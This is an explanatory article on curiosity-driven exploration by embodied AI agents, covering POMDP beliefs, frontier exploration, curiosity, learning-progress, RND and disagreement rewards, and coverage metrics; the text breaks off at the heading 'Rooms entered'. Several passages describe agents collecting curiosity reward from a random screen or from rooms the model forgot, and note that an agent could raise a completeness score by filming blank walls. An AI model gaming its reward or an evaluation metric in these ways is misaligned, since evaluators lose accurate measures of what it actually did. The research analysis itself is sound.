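# Curiosity-driven exploration in embodied AI agents: how coverage and efficiency are measured, and what they mean for safety

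## What does it mean for an embodied agent to explore well?

An embodied agent is a robot, or a simulated body, that perceives the world from one place at a time and has to move to learn more. When it has no map of a place, it explores by moving around, looking, and recording the layout and what is there. *A Survey of Embodied AI* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) lists visual exploration as one of the field's three main research tasks, alongside navigating to a target and answering questions about a scene.

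A typical test starts a robot with a forward-facing camera somewhere inside an unfamiliar building. The robot can move forward, turn left or turn right, and the run ends after a fixed number of steps. Ramakrishnan, Jayaraman and Grauman (2020), in *An Exploration of Embodied Visual Exploration*, built such a test from 3D scans of real buildings with, on average, 516 square metres of floor that a robot can cross. Each forward move covers 25 cm, each turn covers 10 degrees, and the robot gets 500 steps. It can travel at most 125 metres, even if it never turns, and a full look around takes 36 steps, about 7% of the total. The robot can't look everywhere, so it has to choose where to look.

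An embodied agent can choose its actions using a hand-written program, a neural network trained by trial and error, or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text that software turns into movement. VLMs are attractive, according to *RenderMem* (2026), a paper on spatial memory, because they can follow high-level instructions and cope with new environments without retraining for each task.

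### Why one camera image is not enough

The robot's problem has a standard mathematical form, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, took over from operations research. It has six ingredients:

- $S$, the possible states of the world
- $A$, the actions open to the agent
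- $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$
- $R(s,a)$, the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$
- $\Omega$, the possible observations
- $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ once action $a$ has led to state $s'$

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives the observation $o$ but never the state $s$. For a robot in a building, $s$ is the entire layout and the robot's own position and heading, while $o$ is one image, perhaps with depth readings and an estimate of position. The agent can use only its history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, the sequence of observations and actions so far.

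Suppose two corridors look exactly alike, but the way on is left in one and right in the other, and each corridor leads into the other. An agent that picks its action from the current image alone must take the same action in both, so it gets through one and then gets stuck in the other. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, calculates how much this reduces the agent's reward in an abstract two-state problem with the same structure. The agent earns $r$ whenever it gets through and loses $r$ whenever it fails, and a discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of each later step. The last column uses $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ for illustration.

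| What the agent goes by | Total discounted reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The true state | $r/(1-\gamma)$ | 10 |
| The current image, always the same action | at best $r - \gamma r/(1-\gamma)$ | −8 |
| The current image, with a coin flip | 0 on average | 0 |
| Memory of its last action, alternating left and right | at worst $\gamma r/(1-\gamma) - r$ | 8 |

If the agent remembers a single action, it recovers most of what it loses by not seeing the state. A better camera would not help here, because the two images are identical.

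Storing the full history works too, but the history grows without end. The usual remedy is a belief, written $b$, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum updates the old belief to account for the move, the factor $O$ gives more weight to states that fit the new observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the agent computes the belief correctly, the full history adds no information about the current state.

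Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with four cells in a row, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the robot west. If a wall blocks the move, the robot stays put. The robot starts with a probability of one third on each of cells 1, 2 and 4, and goes east. After the move, but before the robot looks, the probabilities of the four cells are 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. It does not see the goal, so the probability of cell 3 falls to zero, and rescaling the rest gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, cell 4 has a probability of 0.736, so the robot has more or less located itself without seeing a landmark.

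A robot can also become less certain of its position as it moves. In Spaan's example, a robot in a circular corridor with three identical doors sees one door, which leaves it with three candidate positions. Seeing a second door makes it nearly certain where it is, but moving further into plain corridor makes it less certain again, because its motion is imprecise and a blank wall is weak evidence of its position.

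In a POMDP, every action has some effect on the state and reveals some information, and a good policy (the rule by which the agent picks actions) takes both into account. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot that drives forward and learns from the crash that it was in a dead end.

In these textbook cases the agent has a map and lacks only its position. An explorer also lacks the map, so its belief has to cover possible layouts. *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI models build up spatial knowledge by exploring, gives the ideal as $B_t(S) \approx P(S \mid h_t)$, where $S$ now stands for the spatial structure and $h_t$ for everything the agent has done and seen. Computing this probability exactly for every layout is infeasible, since a floor plan of 100 by 100 cells, each either free or occupied, allows $2^{10{,}000}$ layouts. Practical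 agents therefore keep something cruder, such as a map, a page of notes or the internal state of a network. The formal set-up of *What Should a Navigator Remember?* (2026), a paper on robots that follow spoken-style directions, includes such a memory, described as "not necessarily an exact Bayesian belief state".

### The occupancy map and the frontier

The most common of the cruder substitutes is the occupancy map, a grid seen from above in which every cell is free, occupied or unexplored. Ramakrishnan and colleagues build theirs from a depth camera. Each pixel gives a distance, which is combined with the camera's position and direction to locate a point in 3D space. The program places these points in the grid and discards any above an upper height threshold. A cell is occupied if any of its remaining points lies above a lower threshold, free if they all lie below it, and unexplored if no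 points remain.

Unlike a full belief, the map commits to one layout, and it depends on the robot having its own position right. But it does record where the robot has no data, and a simple and durable exploration method needs little else. Brian Yamauchi introduced it in 1997. A frontier is the boundary between known free space and unexplored space, and the robot keeps going to frontiers:

1. It takes a sensor reading and updates the map.
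2. It marks the cells where free space borders on unexplored space.
3. It groups neighbouring marked cells into regions and ignores regions that are too small.
4. It plans a path through known free space to the nearest remaining region.
5. It follows the path, steering around obstacles that the map did not contain.
6. It repeats all this until no frontier that it can reach is left.

The project page *Frontier-Based Exploration* describes a run by a real robot, a Nomad 200, in an office cluttered with desks, bookshelves, a sofa and a large conference table. The robot started in the hallway, went through a doorway, worked its way around the office, and then came back out to continue down the hallway. Because the robot always goes to the nearest frontier next, it tends to finish a room before moving on, even though nobody programmed that as a rule.

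Frontier-based exploration needs no training and has a stopping rule, which many later systems lack. But it sends the robot to the nearest frontier whether a cupboard or a whole wing lies behind it. In *Evaluating the efficiency of frontier-based exploration strategies*, Basilico, Amigoni and Behnke (2010) found improvements to Yamauchi's strategy that shorten the robot's path. Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who use frontier exploration as a baseline for learned agents, warn that noisy sensors and motors may disrupt it. The map also records only geometry. The robot marks a cell "free" when its depth camera detects the floor there, even if it has not recognised anything standing nearby, so it can run out of frontiers while knowing little about what the rooms contain.

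### Two meanings of exploration

Researchers use "exploration" for two activities, often in the same paper. The first is part of training. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, or it will never find the ones that lead to reward. This is hardest when rewards are sparse, meaning success is so rare that the agent has almost nothing to learn from. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) addresses this problem for VLM agents with GLANCE, a training method that derives extra reward from the model's own predictions in words.

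The other activity happens during deployment, when the agent arrives somewhere new and gathers information about that particular place. *Explore with Long-term Memory* (2026) describes this activity when it defines embodied exploration as proactively exploring unknown environments. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also describe it when they ask how a new household robot might learn its way around before it is asked to fetch coffee.

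An agent can explore well at deployment without having explored well in training, and the reverse is also possible. Yamauchi's robot explores a new office without any training, while an agent that has mastered one maze over a million attempts may get lost in the next. The main subject here is exploration at deployment, but curiosity is usually used during training. A curiosity reward, which is higher for observations that the agent's own model of the world predicts badly, shapes the policy, and the finished policy then explores places it has never seen. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used 61 scanned buildings for training and 18 others for the test. During the test, the robot has only its sensors and the policy it learned in training.

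### Four parts of exploring well

To explore well, an embodied agent must choose where to look, get there, retain what it saw, and decide when to stop. Seeing as much floor as possible is only one goal it may have, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that an agent that maximises area may neglect objects and then do badly on tasks that involve them. Seeing more is also not always better. Zhang and colleagues stress efficiency, by which they mean aiming each action at what is still uncertain.

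An agent chooses poorly when it leaves an area unfinished to pursue something new. Zhang and colleagues read the exploration logs of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from 2025, by hand and found that it tended to head for any newly discovered door at once, often leaving the current room half scanned. Google's Gemini 3 Pro more often turned on the spot and scanned its surroundings before moving on. Because these findings come from a manual reading, they describe tendencies and don't show how often each behavior occurred.

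To explore well, an agent must be able to carry out the moves it chooses. In *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide*, La Malfa, Alon and colleagues (2026) had eleven VLMs steer a simulated robot through 16 buildings during an evacuation alarm, with a budget of ten steps per room. To move, the model names an object or doorway in view, such as the second chair from the left. The move fails if the target is not in the current image or the robot cannot reach it, and a failed move still uses a step. A wheeled robot can fail more simply, by overshooting a turn.

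Retention is easy to overlook because a robot's path through a building looks the same whether or not the robot remembers what it saw. In one condition, La Malfa and colleagues gave the models no external notepad and asked them to write out their map from memory every ten steps. Claude Sonnet 5.5 correctly wrote down 55% of the objects it had seen clearly, and 76% of those were still in its final map, which therefore held well under half of the objects it had seen clearly. The researchers turned off this model's reasoning mode to save money, so it may be capable of better. An agent can also lose track of where it has looked. If an ordinary list of finds shows no person in the storeroom, the agent may have searched the storeroom or never looked there. The memory in *SafeVantage* (2026) distinguishes the two cases because it stores evidence of what the agent found separately from a record of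 where it searched.

The last part of exploring well is deciding when to stop. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), exploration ends when the agent has established the facts its task requires, when the model declares itself done, or when the budget runs out. The second condition needs the most care because it depends on the model's own judgement of what it has not yet seen. *ObsGraph* (2026) queries the VLM separately about whether to stop and where to go next, so that one decision does not interfere with the other.

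Models often stop exploring too early. In the evacuation test, with a notepad available, the largest Qwen3-VL model ended 96% of its runs by choice with rooms unvisited and steps left, and on average it had entered about half the rooms. Early stopping isn't always due to not knowing how many rooms remain. Zhang and colleagues told their models at the outset how many rooms there were and which objects they contained, and GPT-5.2 still often quit early. In the text-only version of the task, it used 11.4 of its 20 steps on average and left the positions of some objects unresolved.

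## How does a curiosity reward make an agent explore?

When rewards are sparse, an agent may never find one to learn from. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a simulated maze of nine rooms and gave it a reward of 1 for reaching the room furthest from the start, and nothing otherwise. With that reward alone, the agent didn't find the goal in any trial. When they added a curiosity reward, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

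Curiosity is an intrinsic reward, meaning the training program computes it from the agent's own experience without any outside judgment of success.

### Prediction error as a reward

The agent has a forward model $F$, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and the chosen action, so $\hat{s}_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t)$. The reward is the squared error of that prediction:

$$r_t = \lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

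Here $s$ is the agent's own description of its situation, such as a camera image or a list of numbers computed from one, and not the true state of the building. Take a robot that stands at a doorway with an unfamiliar corridor behind it:

1. The policy picks an action, say "forward".
2. The forward model predicts what the robot will see after that action.
3. The robot moves, and the program compares the prediction with the real observation.
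4. The squared difference becomes the reward for this step. It is large, because the model has no experience of the corridor.
5. The program adjusts the forward model so that it would have predicted the corridor a little better.
6. The program adjusts the policy so that "forward" at this doorway becomes more likely, provided the rewards that followed were higher than expected.

Steps 5 and 6 work against each other. Training the forward model shrinks the error, while training the policy steers the robot to wherever the error is still large. As the corridor becomes predictable, its reward fades and the robot goes elsewhere. Because the policy's training also counts later rewards, the robot can learn to cross a predictable room to reach a new one. In practice, the updates happen in batches. Burda and colleagues typically ran 128 copies of an environment at once, and they kept rescaling the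 reward because its size changes as the model improves.

Researchers trained agents on 48 Atari games with curiosity as the only reward. The curious agents collected more game points than a randomly acting agent in 70% to 75% of the games, depending on how the agent encoded its images. The researchers suspect this is largely because designers lay out games so that players who look for something new also make progress.

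### What should the forward model predict?

The simplest choice for $s$ is the raw image, but most of what changes in an image is unimportant. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so the pixel error stays high and the agent keeps watching.

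Their solution is to predict a short list of features, $\phi(s)$, which a network learns to extract from the image. The network learns them through an inverse-dynamics task: given the features of two successive images, guess which action the agent took in between. To tell "forward" from "turn left", the features have to capture how walls and doorways shift in the view. Swaying leaves give no clue about the action, so the training gives the network no reason to encode them. The forward model then predicts the features of the next image, and the reward becomes

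$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

where $\eta$ is a scaling factor. All the parts learn together, by minimising

$$-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] + (1-\beta)\,L_I + \beta\,L_F$$

$L_I$ is the error in guessing the action and $L_F$ is the forward model's error. The minus sign means the policy maximises its reward while the two models minimise their errors. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.1 and $\beta$ to 0.2.

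One test of the filter replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise in a video-game maze where the goal was 270 steps away. The agent with inverse-dynamics features still got a perfect score. An agent that predicted pixels solved the same maze without noise but did much worse when the noise was added.

The filter may also remove too much. Pathak and colleagues want the features to include things the agent can't control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle driven by someone else. But seeing an approaching vehicle doesn't help predict whether the agent has just turned left, so the inverse-dynamics task doesn't guarantee that the features will include the vehicle. Burda and colleagues list this as a possible weakness of the method.

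### The noisy-TV problem

Suppose a robot can either walk down a corridor or look at a screen that shows 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability. Each visit to the corridor halves the prediction error there. For the screen, the best possible prediction is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the model trains.

| Visit | Reward in the corridor | Reward at the screen |
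|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Total over 100 visits | 2 | 25 |

From the fourth visit on, the screen gives more reward than the corridor. An agent that maximises this reward will end up watching the screen even though it has nothing left to learn there, which is known as the noisy-TV problem.

Burda and colleagues put a television in their nine-room maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents did reach the goal consistently after long training. Inverse-dynamics features did not prevent the slowdown. When the agent controls the channel, a change of picture reveals which action it took, so training encourages the features to encode the picture.

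Randomness can also come from the agent's own movements. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a curious agent trained on a version of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one. The agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms. Close to the boundary, it could not predict whether one more step would take it across, so the prediction error there never went away. A robot whose wheels slip could have the same problem at a doorway.

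This can also happen in a building that contains nothing random. The large-scale study warns that a poor learning algorithm, a model that is too simple, or partial observability can have the same effect. For example, a model that receives only the current image can't predict what lies around a corner, even if what's there never changes.

### Learning progress, random networks and disagreement

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" (Burda et al.) lists four causes of prediction error: too little experience of similar situations, randomness in the outcome, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best available model. Only a lack of experience is a good reason to explore. Researchers have proposed several rewards intended to respond to that cause alone.

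The oldest of these rewards learning progress. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991 and to later work by Kaplan and Oudeyer. The agent earns the amount by which its error falls, rather than the error itself:

$$r_t = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}$$

In the example, the corridor gives rewards of 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. The screen gives no reward once the model has learned to predict 0.5, because the error stops falling. Rewarding the drop in error also helps when the outcome is predictable in principle but too hard for the agent's model, since the error doesn't fall there either.

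Measuring how much one experience improved a large network is difficult because the program has to infer it from error values that fluctuate. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was no known computationally feasible way to do this, and the paper on random networks a year later described such methods as needing a lot of computation and being hard to scale.

Random network distillation (RND) changes the question that the agent has to answer. The program creates a target network $f$ with random weights and never changes it. A second network, $\hat{f}$, learns to reproduce the target's output for the images the agent sees, and the reward is its error on the new image $x_{t+1}$:

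$$r_t = \lVert \hat{f}(x_{t+1}) - f(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The agent no longer has to predict which image comes next. The correct output for each image is always the same, so the error can fall to zero even if the images arrive in random order. Suppose the error on each image starts at 1 and halves every time the agent sees that image. Then each image yields a total reward of at most 2, and the screen with its two images yields at most 4, however long the agent watches.

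On the same assumption, a television with 1,000 different pictures could yield up to 2,000. The real figure would be lower, because the network learns something about each picture from the others. White noise never repeats, so its reward falls only as far as the network generalises from one noisy image to the next. RND therefore stops a few random outcomes from attracting the agent, but it may only weaken the pull of an endless supply of new images.

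The best evidence for RND is a comparison in which the researchers changed only the agent's prediction problem. On Montezuma's Revenge, RND reached an average score of 8,152, against 400 for predicting the next state. It also did better on two other games, and about equally well on the remaining three. But RND still failed at long-term planning. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier doors for an immediate reward, and it did this only rarely, by accident.

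The size of the RND reward is also somewhat arbitrary, since the random target network's output is harder to predict for some images than for others. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses what it calls inconsistent bonuses by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution, which lets the researchers analyse how the reward converges. Their analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which they acknowledge may not hold for states that look alike.

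Another remedy is to train several forward models and reward the agent when they disagree. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used five, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the agent's experience. With $k$ models and an average prediction $\bar{F}$, the reward is the variance of their predictions:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert F_i(s_t,a_t) - \bar{F}(s_t,a_t) \rVert^2$$

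In a new corridor, the models' predictions differ because none of the models has data about it. At the screen, each model learns to predict the average of the numbers in its sample. The variance of these averages is about $0.25/n$ after $n$ viewings, so after 100 viewings the reward is about 0.0025, while the prediction error is still 0.25.

The researchers checked this with images of handwritten digits, where a 0 always led to another 0 and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After enough training, prediction error still gave a higher reward for 1s than for 0s, while disagreement gave almost no reward for either. In the maze, disagreement did better than prediction error when the television was present and about as well when it was absent.

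The formula doesn't contain the next observation, so the agent can calculate the reward for an action before taking it. Pathak and colleagues used this property to train a real robot arm directly on the reward. After 700 interactions, about 67% of its actions made contact with objects it had never encountered, compared with 17% of random actions.

Measuring disagreement requires several models instead of one, and a version that used less compute by obtaining its variance from a single network did worse in the researchers' tests. Agreement also doesn't prove that the models are right. The researchers give the example of a bunch of keys, whose movements are very hard to predict but not random. If all five networks are too simple to learn these movements, they may make the same wrong prediction, and the agent will then stop exploring the keys even though a better model could have learned how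 they move.

### Novelty, coverage and reconstruction

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compare curiosity with three other intrinsic rewards, which don't depend on surprise at the next observation. The novelty reward depends on how often the agent has been somewhere:

$$r_t \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s_t)}}$$

The floor is divided into squares, 50 cm wide in large buildings, and the agent's reward at each step is $1/\sqrt{n(s_t)}$, where $n(s_t)$ is the number of visits to the current square. The first visit yields 1, the second 0.71, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. An agent that spends 500 steps in one square collects about 43 in total, while one that enters a new square at every step collects 500.

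If the program counts positions, watching the television earns the agent no extra reward, because its square stays the same whatever is on the screen. But if the program counts images, every frame of white noise is a new state. To count positions correctly, the program needs the agent's true position during training, which a simulator can provide.

The coverage reward is for what the agent sees, wherever it stands. If $A_t$ is the total area seen up to step $t$, the reward is the newly seen area:

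$$r_t \propto A_t - A_{t-1}$$

A glance through a doorway can reveal a whole room, so this reward favours positions with a good view. However, the agent gets nothing for seeing the same area again. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe an agent that starts in the middle of a large building and explores one half. To reach the other half it has to walk back through rooms it has already seen, and no reward encourages it to do so. Their smoothed version therefore gives a smaller reward for familiar areas:

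$$r_t \propto \frac{1}{|C_t|}\sum_{i \in C_t}\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

$C_t$ is the set of map cells in view at step $t$, and $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has seen cell $i$. If four cells are in view, two for the first time and two for the fourth, the reward is $(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.75$. If all four are in view for the fourth time, the reward is still 0.5, whereas the original version would give nothing. The agent earns more by walking through areas it has seen less often, which can lead it to the unexplored half.

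The reconstruction reward is for being able to predict what the rest of the building looks like:

$$r_t \propto -d\big(V(P), \hat{V}_t(P)\big)$$

Here $P$ is a set of positions throughout the building, $V(P)$ is what a camera would see there, $\hat{V}_t(P)$ is the agent's prediction of that view after $t$ steps, and $d$ measures the difference between the two. Predicting every pixel would be too hard, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues have the agent predict only "concepts", such as doors, pillars or arches, which a clustering algorithm finds in the training buildings.

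In practice, reconstruction methods reward the drop in prediction error from one step to the next, which makes them similar to learning-progress methods. This drop is easy to measure because the simulator provides the true views, but relying on those views means that training can't take place in a building nobody has scanned. A curious agent is rewarded for any view that surprises it, while a reconstruction agent is rewarded only if the view improves its predictions about other places.

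Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that curiosity did worst of the four methods in their buildings. They think that partial observability is the likely reason and that better memory might help.

### False novelty

*Remember to be Curious* (2026), a paper on exploring realistic 3D scenes, identifies a failure that doesn't involve randomness. If the forward model keeps no lasting record of a place, the agent gets a new reward each time it returns there.

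Suppose the building has two rooms and the forward model retains only the most recent one. The prediction error returns to 1 whenever the robot changes rooms. The robot can go back and forth and collect a reward of 1 per visit indefinitely, four times what the random screen yields, although nothing in the building is random or new.

The remedies for the noisy television don't solve the problem of forgetting. If the model loses what it learned and then learns it again, the agent earns a learning-progress reward for the relearning, which is 0.5 each time it returns in this example. If five forward models all lose what they learned about a room, their predictions can disagree again there. The trained network in RND can also stop matching its target through forgetting.

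The 2017 forward model of Pathak and colleagues has a related limitation. It changes only gradually, over many training runs, so it learns what to expect in general but keeps no record of the current run. An agent can return to the same surprising spot several times in one run and collect nearly the full reward each time. Some later methods also count visits within each run, but this is difficult with camera images, which rarely repeat exactly.

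The policy can also forget. An agent that can't recognise familiar rooms won't learn to avoid them, even if the reward for visiting them is correctly low. Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave their agent a map and a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, and used the network's internal state as $s$ in the curiosity reward. The agent explored much better than with image features alone, but curiosity still came last among the methods compared.

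### A forward model that remembers the building

*Remember to be Curious* gives both the forward model and the policy a memory. The forward model is a 3D reconstruction of the scene, made with a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. It represents the scene as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs, each with its own position, shape and opacity. To predict the view from any position, a program projects the blobs onto an image and blends them in order of depth. During training, each step works like this:

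1. The simulator provides a colour image, a depth image and the exact camera position. The program adds one blob for each pixel, at the point in space where the depth image places it.
2. Every 16 steps, the program improves the cloud by comparing it with ten randomly chosen earlier views.
3. The agent moves, and the program renders the view that the cloud predicts from the new position.
4. The program blurs both the predicted and the real image, shrinks them by a factor of four, and calculates their mean squared difference, $e_t$. This prevents fine texture from counting as novelty.
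5. If $e_t$ is above a threshold $\tau$, the view counts as new.

The reward has only two values:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} r_{\text{new}} & \text{if } e_t > \tau \\ r_{\text{old}} & \text{if } e_t \le \tau \end{cases}$$

The value for new views is 0.5, but the paper is inconsistent about the value for familiar views. There, $r_{\text{old}}$ is defined as negative and described as a small penalty, yet the training settings list it as $2 \times 10^{-4}$, without a minus sign. A misprint seems likely, but nothing else in the paper shows which sign is correct. The amount is tiny either way, because over a full run of 1,024 steps familiar views would add or subtract at most about 0.2, less than the reward for a single new view.

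Because the program renders the prediction from the position the camera actually reached, uncertainty about the agent's movement doesn't count as surprise. A room also stays in the cloud after the agent leaves it, so the agent gets little or no reward for going back.

The policy has to find new places without this reconstruction, which exists only during training. It receives colour images and its own past actions, but no depth readings or map. A network compresses each image and the action before it into a list of numbers called a token. The policy chooses each action using an attention mechanism over a window of recent tokens, along with a running memory that holds older information. It can use this history to recognise a junction and take the branch it hasn't tried.

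As with the original coverage reward, the agent gets no useful reward on the way back through familiar rooms. The researchers therefore mixed random actions into the training, so that the agent would sometimes reach the areas beyond them by chance. They reduced the share of random actions from 20% to zero over 5 million steps, starting at step 25 million of 110 million.

The researchers removed parts of the system to find out which memory mattered. When they replaced the reconstruction with the learned forward model from 2017, the agent spun in place or got stuck against the scenery. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the reconstruction also uses depth images and exact positions. In a more direct test, they limited the reconstruction to the last 64 images, and the agent wandered only locally. Shortening the policy's memory also made exploration worse. Both results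 support the paper's explanation of false novelty.

The method assumes that nothing in the scene moves. If a person walked past or a television changed channels, the real view would repeatedly differ from the reconstruction, and the agent would get the full reward whenever the difference exceeded the threshold. The researchers hope that video models, which generate the next view from an action, will eventually handle moving scenes, but these models don't yet remember places well enough. When they had one such model, LingBot-World, turn a full circle on the spot, it produced an entirely different scene from the one it started with.

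## How is coverage measured?

A curiosity reward makes a poor score for exploration, because an agent can collect plenty of it from a random television or from rooms that its model has forgotten. To find out how much of a building the agent covered, an evaluator instead compares a record of the run with a complete description of the building. Coverage is the share that the agent visited or saw:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{what the agent visited or saw}}{\text{what there was to visit or see}}$$

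A coverage score depends heavily on what the evaluator counts. Suppose a building has 5 rooms, 100 square metres of floor and 40 objects that a robot could see from at least one position. If a robot enters 4 rooms, sees 70 square metres of floor and sees 18 objects clearly, its coverage for that run is 80% by rooms, 70% by area and 45% by objects.

### Grid cells visited

The simplest count uses only the robot's path. The evaluator lays a grid over the floor and marks every cell that the robot enters:

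$$C_{\text{cells}} = \frac{\text{cells entered}}{\text{cells the robot could enter}}$$

Ignoring furniture, the example building has 400 cells if each cell is 50 cm wide. If the robot drives 30 metres in straight lines along the grid and never crosses its own path, it enters about 60 cells and scores 15%. With cells one metre wide, the same drive enters about 30 of 100 cells and scores 30%. Two scores are therefore comparable only if the cells are the same size. Cell size can vary even within one study. Ramakrishnan and colleagues, for example, base their novelty reward on a grid with cells 30 cm wide in small buildings and 50 cm wide in others.

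The evaluator has to know the robot's true position at every step and which cells it could have entered. A simulator provides both. In a real building, an error in the estimated position can lead the evaluator to count a cell that the robot never reached.

Cell coverage doesn't show how the robot divided its time. An agent that keeps moving gets the same score as one that enters the same cells early on and then gets stuck. Yu, Chang and Kanai (2018), in *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, used a second measure, coverage entropy, to tell such agents apart. If $n_i$ is the number of visits to cell $i$, the share of visits that went to this cell is $p_i = n_i / \sum_j n_j$, and the entropy is

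$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is highest when the agent has visited all cells equally often, and zero when every visit went to one cell. Suppose two robots each spend 100 steps in the example building, where each room counts as one cell, and both enter 4 of the 5 rooms. The first spends 25 steps in each room it enters, so its entropy is 2 bits, close to the maximum of 2.32 for five rooms. The second spends 97 steps in one room and one step in each of the other three it enters, so its entropy is only 0.24 bits.

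Yu and colleagues tested agents for 30,000 steps in a simple simulated landscape with a spot that pulled the agent in and corners where it could get trapped. They divided the landscape into a 50-by-50 grid. The spot captured an agent that acted at random, and the entropy of its visits fell as they became concentrated there. The curious agents covered new cells faster and maintained a higher entropy, because they kept moving away from the spot.

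A robot can score well on both measures without learning anything about the rooms. For example, a robot that drives up and down in even rows with its camera covered enters every cell about equally often. The evaluator can detect this only by counting what the robot saw.

### Area and volume seen

Area coverage counts the floor that came into the robot's view. If $A_T$ is the area seen by the end of the run, then

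$$C_{\text{area}} = \frac{A_T}{A_{\text{total}}}$$

which is 70/100, or 70%, in the example. The same robot entered only 15% of the 50 cm cells, because it can see many cells from one position. How many depends on the surroundings, since a robot in an open hall sees further than one between shelves.

To calculate this score, the evaluator needs a true floor plan, the robot's depth readings and its true position. The robot's own map isn't enough, because errors in estimating how far the robot has turned may make the same corridor appear in two places. The map would then show more floor than the robot has seen.

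Volume coverage applies the same formula to small cubes instead of squares. If the ceilings in the example are 2.5 metres high, the total is 250 cubic metres. A robot that has seen the whole floor of a storeroom may not have looked at the top shelves or under the workbench, and only the volume score would show this. However, the evaluator needs a full 3D model to calculate this score, and a robot with a fixed forward-facing camera could never reach 100%.

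Neither score reflects how well the robot saw anything. A glance through a doorway can add 20 square metres of floor, even if everything at the far end of the room is too small in the image to recognise. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore report the number of objects and landmarks visited alongside area. An object counts as visited only if the robot is close to it with nothing blocking its view. A landmark is a view that contains something found nowhere else in the building, such as a decorated fireplace.

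Researchers also test whether the exploration was useful. In one test, the robot goes back to its starting point and must reach a given location using the map it made. In another, it receives a photo taken somewhere in the building and must work out where the camera was. A robot that earned its area score through quick glances may have missed the dead ends and details it needs for these tests.

### Surface completeness and distance to the true surface

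A building also has walls, ceilings and furniture, which a floor plan leaves out. *Remember to be Curious* measures how much of these surfaces the agent saw, following an earlier method:

1. A program picks 200,000 points at random on the surfaces of the 3D scan, using only parts that the agent could reach.
2. It takes the images from the run and uses the true depth of each pixel to place that pixel in 3D space. These are the observed points.
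3. For each of the 200,000 true points, it finds the distance $d_i$ to the nearest observed point.

Completeness is the share of true points that have an observed point within 5 cm, and the second score is the average distance:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[d_i \le 5\text{ cm}] \qquad\qquad \bar{d} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This method requires an existing scan of the whole building and the true camera position for every image.

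A point 6 cm from the nearest observed point can lower completeness as much as a point in a room the agent never found. The average distance to the nearest observed point distinguishes the two cases. Suppose two agents both reach 70% completeness, and the points they saw are on average 1 cm from an observed point. The first agent missed many small patches, each about 10 cm from something it saw, so its average distance is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 cm. The second missed a wing of the building, whose surfaces are on average 2 metres from anything it saw, so its average distance is about 61 cm.

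The paper's results include a milder case, in which its curious agent and a map-based agent with a depth camera had almost the same completeness (74.9% and 74.6%) after 1,024 steps in one set of buildings. The average distances were 14 cm and 18 cm, which suggests that the surfaces the curious agent missed were closer to ones it had seen.

Because the program spreads its points evenly, large surfaces dominate both scores. A bare wall of 10 square metres receives about a thousand times as many points as a switch measuring 10 cm by 10 cm. An agent can therefore raise its completeness score by filming blank walls while skipping cluttered shelves. The evaluator needs a count of objects to detect this.

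### Rooms entered

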